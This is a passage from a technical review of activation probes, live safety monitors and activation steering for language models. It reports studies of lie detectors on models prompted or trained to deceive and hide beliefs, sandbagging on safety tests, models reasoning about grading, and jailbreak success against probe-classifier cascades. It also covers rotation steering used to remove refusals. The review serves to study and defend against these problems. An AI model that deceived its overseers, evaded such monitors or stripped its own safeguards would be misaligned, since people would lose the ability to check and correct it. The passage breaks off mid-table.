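Al Zami and colleagues applied this method to the wording of denials, estimating u by subtracting the hidden states of scripted assertions from those of scripted denials. Removing u lowered their knowledge detector's AUROC from 0.865 to 0.349 on the full dataset of denied knowledge, but barely changed it on the identical replies (0.793 to 0.792). The detector's success therefore depended on wording in the full dataset but not in the identical replies. The method removes only the part of a confound that lies along u, and if u overlaps with the target feature, it also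 removes some of that feature.

Models may be less certain of their next token when they lie, so a deception probe could be measuring uncertainty. Kumar tested this by removing the part of the probe's score that was predictable from uncertainty, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

### Mentioned, represented or intended

A feature can be "present" in several senses. The text may mention it, as a news report about a cyberattack does. The model may represent a concept that the text never names, like "spider" in the earlier example about an animal that spins webs. Or an agent may be about to carry out a cyberattack. The sense a detector learns depends on its training labels.

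*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) shows how much these senses can differ. The researchers trained probes for 17 concepts, then gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", sometimes with an instruction to include or avoid a concept. The table gives the probe output after the first layer, averaged over all tokens.

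| Added instruction | Probe output | Replies that named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 10% |
| Include a white bear | 0.76 | 48% |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0.79 | 0% |
| Do not allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0.66 | 0% |

The probe output was about the same whether the instruction asked for the concept or prohibited it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model may need to keep a concept active in order to avoid it. A simpler explanation is that the prohibition itself contains the concept, either by name or as a description, and the average includes those tokens. At the last token, the increase caused by the direct prohibition was largest in the first few layers and then faded. The replies became only slightly more similar in meaning to the prohibited concept. A high score from such a probe would be poor evidence that the model was about to write about the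 concept.

### Probes for deception

A deception detector is meant to find intentions. The best-known design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training data as pairs of examples in which the model's reply is the same factual statement. The examples differ in their system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). One prompt instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive one.

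A logistic regression probe learns to distinguish the two system prompts using the hidden states of the reply. Its input leaves out the last five tokens, so a statement might stop at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. Since the words are identical under both prompts, the probe has to rely on how the system prompt changes the hidden states. To score a new reply, the method averages the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

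According to Natarajan and colleagues, this probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in settings such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The original work also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that detection rate only by repeating an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold to flag 1% of the individual tokens in harmless replies, rather than 1% of the replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

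Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested several lie detectors in two settings. In the first, system prompts told models to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. In the second, they used 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. One kind assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief.

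The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
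| Classifier on its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes still ranked trained lies above honest replies more often than not, but their thresholds no longer separated the two well. The two probes seem to have done poorly for different reasons. The first was also close to guessing when a system prompt alone made the model keep the user's gender secret, so it already struggled with this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that case, so training probably weakened it. A language model that read each model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them.

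Other tests also found uneven performance. On Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689 for the standard probe across ten datasets, but only 0.374 on one in which models contradict facts they have learned. The best single alternative pair of system prompts raised the average to 0.721, and choosing a pair for each dataset, such as one about lying under pressure, raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 figure is too optimistic because they chose the pairs using the test results. They also note that earlier work found false alarms on fiction and role-play, as in the worked example.

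Detectors can also fail at strict thresholds. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained by Al Zami and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.936 on the dataset of denied knowledge, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. They also compared six detectors using a separate threshold for each dataset, set to flag 1% of its honest replies. Even then, none caught more than 47% of the lies on average. Accuracy can fall further when inputs or training make the feature harder to detect.

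### Whether the labels mean deception

Some evidence suggests that these probes detect something about deception. The original probe was trained on simple factual statements and still worked on text about insider trading, which shares almost no vocabulary with them. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all the detectors did better on more capable models. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive, regardless of the content.

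A probe that detects only the instruction to lie could also produce the last result. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. The probes separated these examples from honest ones as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 in both cases. The model may still have intended to lie when it answered correctly, so the probes could be detecting intent. They could equally be detecting that the system prompt asks for lies, and such data cannot distinguish the two.

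Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the labels for deception are unreliable. Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something, but a model can make false statements for other reasons. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so only by reflex. A model may also be writing fiction. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who can hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a novel, and the test would count the false assurance in its answer as dishonest.

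A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually still claimed to be Qwen after they told it to stop role-playing, so it may have been answering honestly. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer to a question about a dangerous virus but then told the user that the error was deliberate, so the answer was hardly an attempt to deceive.

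Model organisms don't fully solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user in 23% of new situations. If a model doesn't hold the belief, a detector that finds no lie may be right, but the benchmark will count it as wrong. Cooney and colleagues also trained their own organisms, which acted on their hidden beliefs more consistently. One, based on Qwen 3.6 27B, acted on its belief about the user's gender in 78% of new situations.

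Researchers can label a statement as a lie only if they have another way to establish what the model believes, such as its written reasoning. Benchmarks therefore leave out lies that no existing method can verify, and a detector's benchmark results may not carry over to those lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one of several tools for auditing a model, but cannot support confident claims about what it believes.

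## Monitoring a model while it runs

A live monitor applies a detector while a model is answering real users. It has to score text as fast as the model reads and writes it, and the operator has to decide beforehand what a high score will trigger. Getting the hidden states takes no extra computation, because the model already computes them to produce its reply.

### One request through a monitor

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a famous computer worm spread, and the operator runs a probe to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. The model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass (a single run through all its layers), which produces a hidden state for each prompt token at each layer. The probe computes a score, w · h + b, from each token's hidden state h at its chosen layer, and an aggregation rule combines the scores. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can refuse before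 the model writes anything.

Otherwise the model starts its reply. Each new token takes another forward pass and adds one hidden state per layer, which the probe also scores. The system updates a running score, compares it with the threshold again, and then releases the token to the user.

Suppose the running score is an exponential moving average with γ = 0.1 and stands at −3 after some harmless text. The system escalates to a stronger classifier above 0 and stops the reply above 3. One stray token that scores 5 raises the average only to −2.2, which triggers neither action. If the reply turns into attack instructions and every token scores 5, the average after k such tokens is 5 − 8 × 0.9ᵏ, which passes 0 at the fifth token and 3 at the fourteenth. Smoothing prevents some false alarms but adds a short delay, during which the user receives part of the harmful text unless the system holds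 tokens back.

The system might also respond to a high score more mildly, by only logging the conversation for later review or by replacing the answer with an abstention such as "I don't know". A false alarm affects the user little if it only triggers a log entry or a second check. Blocking a reply needs a stricter threshold because a false alarm then deprives the user of the answer.

### Checking the prompt and checking the reply

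Checking the prompt once is simple, and refusing at that point saves the computation needed to write a reply. But a prompt check can't detect anything that first appears in the reply, such as an invented date. Some harmful requests are also easier to recognise once the model has begun to answer them.

Checking every token covers the reply, but it gives the detector many more chances to raise a false alarm, and one alarm can end the answer. The detector also needs training data from replies and has to judge unfinished text.

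*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of monitoring both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one language model to classify the prompt and another to classify the reply without seeing the prompt. The team replaced them with an exchange classifier, a single language model that assesses the prompt and then re-evaluates the conversation as the reply grows. People paid to try to defeat the safeguards found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute, which is a reason to look for a method that needs less.

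### What a monitor costs

A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional hidden state performs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations per token. A language model performs about two operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter language model used as a classifier performs about 16 billion, two million times as many as the probe. A monitored model with 70 billion parameters already performs about 140 billion operations per token. The classifier would add about 11% to that, and the probe would add less than 0.00001%.

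A probe that uses every layer still takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions. McKenzie and colleagues list the model as having 62 layers of 5,376 dimensions, which would give about 667,000. Either figure is less than a ten-thousandth of the operations per token that a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs.

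These counts leave out the work of collecting labels and training. They may also overstate the gap when a model is prompted to classify a conversation it has just processed. McKenzie and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B, but they put the conversation into a new template, so the model had to process it again. They note that appending the question to the original conversation could avoid much of this repeated processing, though it might change the accuracy.

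Only someone with access to the hidden states can run a probe, which means a company serving its own model or anyone running an open-weight model on their own hardware. A customer who uses a model through a standard text interface receives only its text, but can feed that text to an open model and probe that model instead. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried this with five open models in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own model. However, this approach loses the computational saving of a probe, because the second model has to process all the text.

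### How Constitutional Classifiers++ uses probes

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". The newest version adds a linear probe.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary logistic regression would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores of the latest 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z_t, and they weighted the loss at each token by

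w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

with τ = 1. If the smoothed scores in a harmful exchange are −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets about 99% of the weight, so the probe pays almost no penalty for rating the opening harmless. If a harmless exchange gets the same scores, the false peak at the end also carries 99% of the weight, and the penalty is large. This suits a live monitor, where one false peak is enough to interrupt a reply.

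In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

The team trained the probe on the concatenated hidden states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract dangerous information. To compare detectors fairly, they set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time. This rate was almost as low as that of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, and lower than that of a classifier a third of that size. Probes on fewer layers did worse, as did probes trained without the smoothing or the weighting.

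But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Few ordinary chats resemble a chemist's questions, so calibration on WildChat gives little indication of how often a chemist will be refused.

#### Combining the probe with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues then averaged the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier before converting them to probabilities. Averaging helps when the two make different errors. Suppose the threshold is 1. One attack scores 4 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, and another scores −1 on the probe and 4 on the classifier. Each detector alone misses one attack, but both attacks average 1.5 and are flagged.

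Two results suggest that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different errors. First, their rankings of the test exchanges agreed less than the rankings of the two external classifiers did. This is weak evidence on its own, because scores can differ without the mistakes differing, and two fine-tuned language models are likely to resemble each other. More persuasively, adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced successful attacks much more than adding the smaller classifier did. The team chose the weights that performed best on the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

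The averaged score also works in a cascade, where the classifier runs only when the probe's score is high. On the test exchanges, the cascade stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute.

#### From test data to real traffic

The saving in compute was less than a hundredfold on real traffic. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, scoring the traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, so the classifier's workload fell about 18-fold compared with checking everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving, but that is relative to their older exchange classifier. A newer classifier had already cut compute to a third by itself.

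The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative compute | Serious failures found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
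| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to defeat is much weaker, because it depends on testers having found only one failure. If the system's true failure rate were the same as that of the cascade without a probe, and attempts were independent, testers would still find at most one failure about half the time. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed some of the questions between rounds.

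The paper compares the refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. But the table also shows that both systems with exchange classifiers but no probe refused fewer queries. The rates include correctly blocked requests, so they are not false positive rates. All four are low enough that most users would rarely notice the filter.

Software faults around a detector can matter as much as its accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the serving infrastructure could make the defence vulnerable, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

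### High-stakes conversations

A monitor can also check for situations where a mistake by the model would do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. For their high-stakes probe, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training conversations in four languages and removed those in which words like "trivial" revealed how high the stakes were. They read the hidden states after layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

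The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916 across six test collections, including medical transcripts and conversations with tools. Probes on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.913 and 0.887, so the method does not depend on a very large model. A classifier based on word frequencies did far worse. The probe did worst on a collection of texts about mental health, where nearly all the language-model classifiers beat it, and McKenzie and colleagues could not explain why.

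The paper gives two sets of figures for prompted language models, so it is less clear how the probe compares with them. The prompted Llama-3.1-8B has an average AUROC of 0.877 in one place and 0.916 in another, while the 70B model has 0.929 and 0.970. The probe on the 8B model scores above 0.877 but below 0.916. In both sets, the prompted 70B model scores higher than the probe on its own hidden states.

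At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe misses more than half of the high-stakes conversations, so McKenzie and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. If the probe escalates 30% of ordinary traffic to the second classifier, the cascade still needs about 30% of the compute that running that classifier on everything would take. Adding only 32 examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the probe.

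### Invented names, dates and citations

Language models sometimes state false details fluently, which researchers call hallucination. A long answer can contain both true and false details, so a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are false. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to mark the names, dates and citations that a model had made up.

The training data came from long factual answers written by models. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out each entity in these answers and searched the web for evidence to support it. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so labelling every token as false would mislead the probe. Training therefore started with token labels and gradually shifted to using the probe's highest score within each phrase.

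The team trained a second version with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's own layers. The adapters change the hidden states to make the feature easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. The team kept this side effect small by penalizing differences between the next-token probabilities with and without the adapters.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B. The baselines estimate how uncertain the model is, either from its next-token probabilities or from how much its answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The medical answers and maths problems came from datasets that the researchers kept out of training.

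| Text | Best uncertainty baseline | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Solutions to maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, next-token uncertainty did slightly better than the linear probe (0.94 against 0.92). On long answers, probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, so the expensive labelling of long answers seems necessary.

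At a false positive rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities in long factual answers, and the version with adapters caught 72%. At that rate, an answer with 50 correct entities would produce about five false alarms. Some of these may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted mistakes in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the unchanged entities.

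Obeso and colleagues also let the detector interrupt the model. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80%, and fewer than 30% of those attempts were correct. The system stopped a reply as soon as any token scored above the threshold, and answered "I don't know" instead. The remaining answers were more often right, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the method is not reliable enough for production.

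### Tool calls before the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a probe could predict if a model would call a tool, such as a weather service, before the model had written any reasoning. The tool probes of Sun and colleagues instead predicted whether a task required a tool.

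Logistic probes fitted to the hidden state just before the first reasoning token had an AUROC above 0.90 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on each of two collections of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' early predictions matched their predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

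Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes its choice before it deliberates. But the prompt lists the available tools, and in many cases none of them fits the request. A probe that detected only this mismatch would also predict the action well, so the AUROC by itself can't show that the model has already decided. A monitor can use the prediction whichever explanation is right, for example to prepare an approval step for a risky call. Blocking the call at this stage would be premature because the prediction sometimes changes during the reasoning.

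### Reading the text instead

A monitor can also work on the model's output or its written reasoning, called its chain of thought. A language model that reads this text can look for problems nobody has collected examples of, and a person can check the passage that caused an alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Someone reading the reasoning can recognise this without a trained probe. In Cooney and colleagues' lie-detection tests, a reader of the reasoning did better than the probes, although the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

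But the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action. Esakkiraja and colleagues altered hidden states so that a model called a tool it would not otherwise have called. In one example, the user asked for a song and the only tool was a volume control. The altered model wrote that the user must want the volume set to 100. Two language models judged the reasoning in these cases. For Qwen3-4B on one collection, they agreed on 58 changed decisions, and in 53 of those they found that the reasoning relied on invented facts or intentions. This shows that a model can justify a choice that its reasoning did not produce, but not how often that happens without such alterations.

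Reading text is also slower, because the monitor has to wait for the words and then do its own computation. Letting the monitor reason before it decides adds more delay and does not always help. In the high-stakes tests, reasoning raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-12B from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered that of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.970 to 0.928.

### What developers say they use

Google says it uses the cyberattack probes described earlier for Gemini. Anthropic's paper describes the probe cascade as the system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a second-hand account by the security vendor NeuralTrust, the later Claude Opus 5 has a similar design for cyber misuse, in which a probe screens the activations of all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

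OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had added "activation classifiers to detect cyberabuse" for GPT-5.6. They work alongside the refusals it trains into its models, other safety classifiers, and analysis of past use. OpenAI credits the changes as a whole with making its safeguards more robust, so its statement does not show how much the activation classifiers contribute.

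## Changing the output by changing hidden states

A developer can steer a language model by altering its hidden state after a chosen layer during the forward pass. The remaining layers then compute the output from the altered state. The model's weights stay the same, so the developer can adjust the change or turn it off for each request.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's hidden states on two contrasting prompts and adds it to the hidden states while the model writes. Rimsky and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which averages such differences over many labelled pairs to get the mean difference described earlier. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In the same year, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic produced the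 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration mentioned earlier by fixing one SAE latent at a high value.

### Four ways to edit a hidden state

For example, the hidden state h = (3, 4) has length 5, and its value along the direction d = (1, 0) is h · d = 3. The table shows four operations on h.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add with strength α = 2 | h + αd | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| Remove the component | h − (h · d)d | (0, 4) | 4 |
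| Clamp to c = 1 | h − (h · d)d + cd | (1, 4) | 4.1 |
| Rotate towards d | 5(cos θ · d + sin θ · v) | (4, 3) | 5 |

In the last row, v is the unit vector (0, 1) along the rest of the state, and θ is the new angle to d. This rotation reduces the angle from about 53 degrees to 37.

Adding a feature's vector to the hidden states works well for behaviour that the model would not otherwise show, such as a new tone. It moves every hidden state by the same amount, even where the feature is already strong.

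Removing a feature makes sense when the model should stop using it, and there is no strength to tune. But zero is not always a neutral value. If ordinary hidden states have values between 5 and 7 along d, setting them all to zero puts them far outside the range that later layers normally receive. In that case, clamping them to 5 is safer. Clamping also gives every input the same level of the feature, so it works well for keeping an SAE latent high throughout an answer.

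Rotation keeps the length of the hidden state, so it avoids diluting the updates that later layers add. Each layer computes its update from a copy of the state rescaled to a standard length. Rescaled to length one, (5, 4) becomes (0.78, 0.62) and (4, 3) becomes (0.80, 0.60), which are nearly the same. But the layer adds its update to the unscaled state, and an update of a given size changes a longer vector less. Rotation also has a natural limit, since no state can point further towards d than d itself.

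In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) used a rotation-based method to make five open chat models less likely to refuse requests. When the steering directions were ordinary mean differences, 74% to 93% of attacks with harmful requests succeeded, and scores on six short general tests fell by at most 4.3 points. Anyone who can run an open model can do the same, so steering can undo safety training as well as support it.

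### How the change reaches the next word

Suppose a developer adds a vector δ to the hidden state of one token after layer 15 of 32. Layer 16 reads the changed state and computes a different update, as do the layers after it. δ stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it. Attention also carries the change to later tokens.

After the last layer, the final token's hidden state has changed by some total Δ. This includes δ, if the developer steered that token, and all the differences in the updates. Apart from the final rescaling, the change multiplies the odds of token a against token b by

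exp(Δ · (u_a − u_b))

where u_a and u_b are the output vectors of the two tokens. If the dot product is 2, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4. A steered word becomes part of the text, so it can influence later predictions even after the steering stops.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually steer near the middle of the model, because later layers may cancel or distort a change made early, and a change made late leaves few layers to turn it into behaviour. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tried every layer on validation data and chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer varied little between behaviours.

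Middle layers can be the wrong place to steer a model's factual answers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied prompts that a single token completes correctly, such as "Paris is the capital of", and measured how often the logit lens's top token at each layer was correct. In Gemma-2-2B, this accuracy was zero up to layer 15 of 26 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

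Steering generally worked at layers where the lens was accurate. Billa took prompts whose answer was London and steered the model towards "Paris". At layer 13 this had no effect, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". For four of five groups of prompts, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy achieved at least 99.7% of the best effect at any layer, but for the fifth group, geography, it achieved only 0.1%.

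The lens also helped predict which concepts could be steered. Billa built 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each and compared each set's peak lens accuracy with the largest effect of steering. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 in the two weakest cases but stayed above 0.8 in the others.

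These tests favour late layers because success means producing one particular token, and a late change reaches the output vectors almost intact. A behaviour such as refusal spans many words, and in Billa's demonstration of it, changing the middle layer worked. Developers should therefore test different layers on the kind of output that matters in their application.

The developer also has to choose which tokens' hidden states to change. Tan and colleagues changed only the last token's, where the model was about to choose an answer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) changed the hidden states of the reply's tokens but not the prompt's. Changing the prompt's as well would give the vector more influence, but would also alter the model's representation of the request.

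### Which hidden states to build the vector from

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as sycophancy. Each vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on replies that show the trait and on replies that do not. Researchers can use it to monitor and control the trait.

This recipe assumes that hidden states from text showing a trait are good for producing that trait. Ye and colleagues tested this assumption on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered the models to mention things such as cats or coffee, to adopt styles such as flattery, to refuse, or to answer with nonsense. They counted a reply as a success only if a language model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The table shows the average success rate for vectors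 built from different hidden states.

| Text used to build the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best steering vectors came from the moment before the model answered, when no example of the behaviour had appeared, and the worst came from answers that displayed it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a steering vector should capture what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

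This explanation is hard to test with style, because a model halfway through a flattering reply is also about to write more flattery. Ye and colleagues therefore used tasks that end with the answer, such as giving the antonym of "big". Hidden states from just before "small" steered far better than averages that included "small". They also took vectors built from instructions, questions and answers together, and removed the component along a direction taken from just before an answer. Success in Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.521 to 0.305, so much of the effect had come from that component.

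The hidden state before an answer also contains information about the question and the format of the chat. To remove this information, Ye and colleagues ran each prompt a second time without the instruction and examples that called for the behaviour, and subtracted the second hidden state from the first. For a vector about dogs, both prompts might end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", but only the first would make "dog" likely. Subtracting these states instead of those from ordinary negative examples raised the success of mean vectors from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen.

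Each score is the best across many layers and strengths, so a developer using one fixed setting should expect lower scores. When the settings were chosen on separate questions, vectors from before the answer still beat those from answers alone. Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about source texts, but on fewer traits. The two groups' results don't settle whether building persona vectors from earlier hidden states would improve them.

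### Strength and side effects

For a mean difference, a strength of 1 moves the average negative example to the average positive one. A negative strength moves examples in the opposite direction. Tan and colleagues tried values from −1.5 to 1.5. Increasing the strength usually produces more of the target behaviour up to a point, but it also damages the model's other abilities.

One reason is the rescaling before each layer. Suppose the second coordinate of the state (3, 4) holds information about the user's question. Its rescaled value is 0.80. Adding 2 along d leaves the coordinate at 4 but lowers its rescaled value to 0.62, and adding 20 lowers it to 0.17. The later layers then receive a strong signal for the steered feature and little else, and the model may repeat itself or ignore instructions.

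Steering can also misdirect attention. An attention head compares a query vector q for the current token with a key vector k_j for every token j it can attend to, and gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q · k_j / √m), where m is the length of the vectors. Adding λr to the query multiplies that quantity by

exp(λ r · k_j / √m)

Tokens whose keys align with r gain attention, and other tokens lose it. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the price in a maths problem and 20% to filler words. If steering raises the filler words' scores by 2 relative to the price's score, the price's share of attention drops to 35%.

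Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found that a head typically gives 80% of its attention to fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens, and that steering often moves attention away from those tokens. In one example, the steered model wrote that a problem did not include the cost of a pizza, although it did. Luo and colleagues looked for the differences in keys that separate the important tokens from the rest on ordinary tasks. In the 20% of heads most at risk, they then removed the parts of the steering vector that lay along those differences. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model rated corrigibility (acceptance of correction by humans) from 1 to 4, and the other columns are percentages.

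| Steering method | Corrigibility | Truthful and informative answers | Instruction following | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Rotation | 2.18 | 56.9 | 19.5 | 60.5 |
| Adding to the queries | 3.22 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 22.5 |
| Adding to the queries, attention protected | 3.19 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 66.6 |

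Protecting attention kept almost all the steering effect and removed most of the damage. It also helped with long texts. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its replies in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens. Retrieval accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with protection. Attention explains the damage most clearly when only the queries are steered. Changing the hidden state also alters the keys, values and MLPs, so attention may account for less of the damage in that case.

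The table probably overstates how much steering usually harms a model's other abilities. Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength to maximise the target behaviour, without considering those abilities, and then used the same strength on the general tests. In a toxicity experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, contrastive activation addition lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. A claim that steering has small side effects is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the strength used and the size of the intended effect.

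### Correcting the vector from layer to layer

Many methods steer at several layers, but a change at one layer alters the hidden states at the next, so vectors computed on the unsteered model may no longer suit the later layers. One remedy is to compute the vectors one layer at a time, with steering already applied at the earlier layers. At layer k, researchers measure the remaining gap r(k) between the average hidden states of the desired and undesired examples.

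Nguyen and colleagues add two terms from control engineering, where devices such as cruise controls correct an error using its present size, its past total and its rate of change. Their steering vector is

s(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

where K_p, K_i and K_d are constants. As an example in one dimension, let the gaps at three successive layers be 4, 2 and 1, and the constants 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The vector at the third layer is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55. The middle term pushes harder when a gap has persisted, and the last one eases off when the gap is closing quickly.

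Although the method uses feedback, it does not adjust the strength for each request. Nguyen and colleagues compute the gaps from averages over a training dataset and fix the vectors before use. They tested the vectors on 1,000 prompts that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perplexity in the table measures how badly the model predicts sentences from Wikipedia, so lower is better.

| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
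|---|---|---|---|---|
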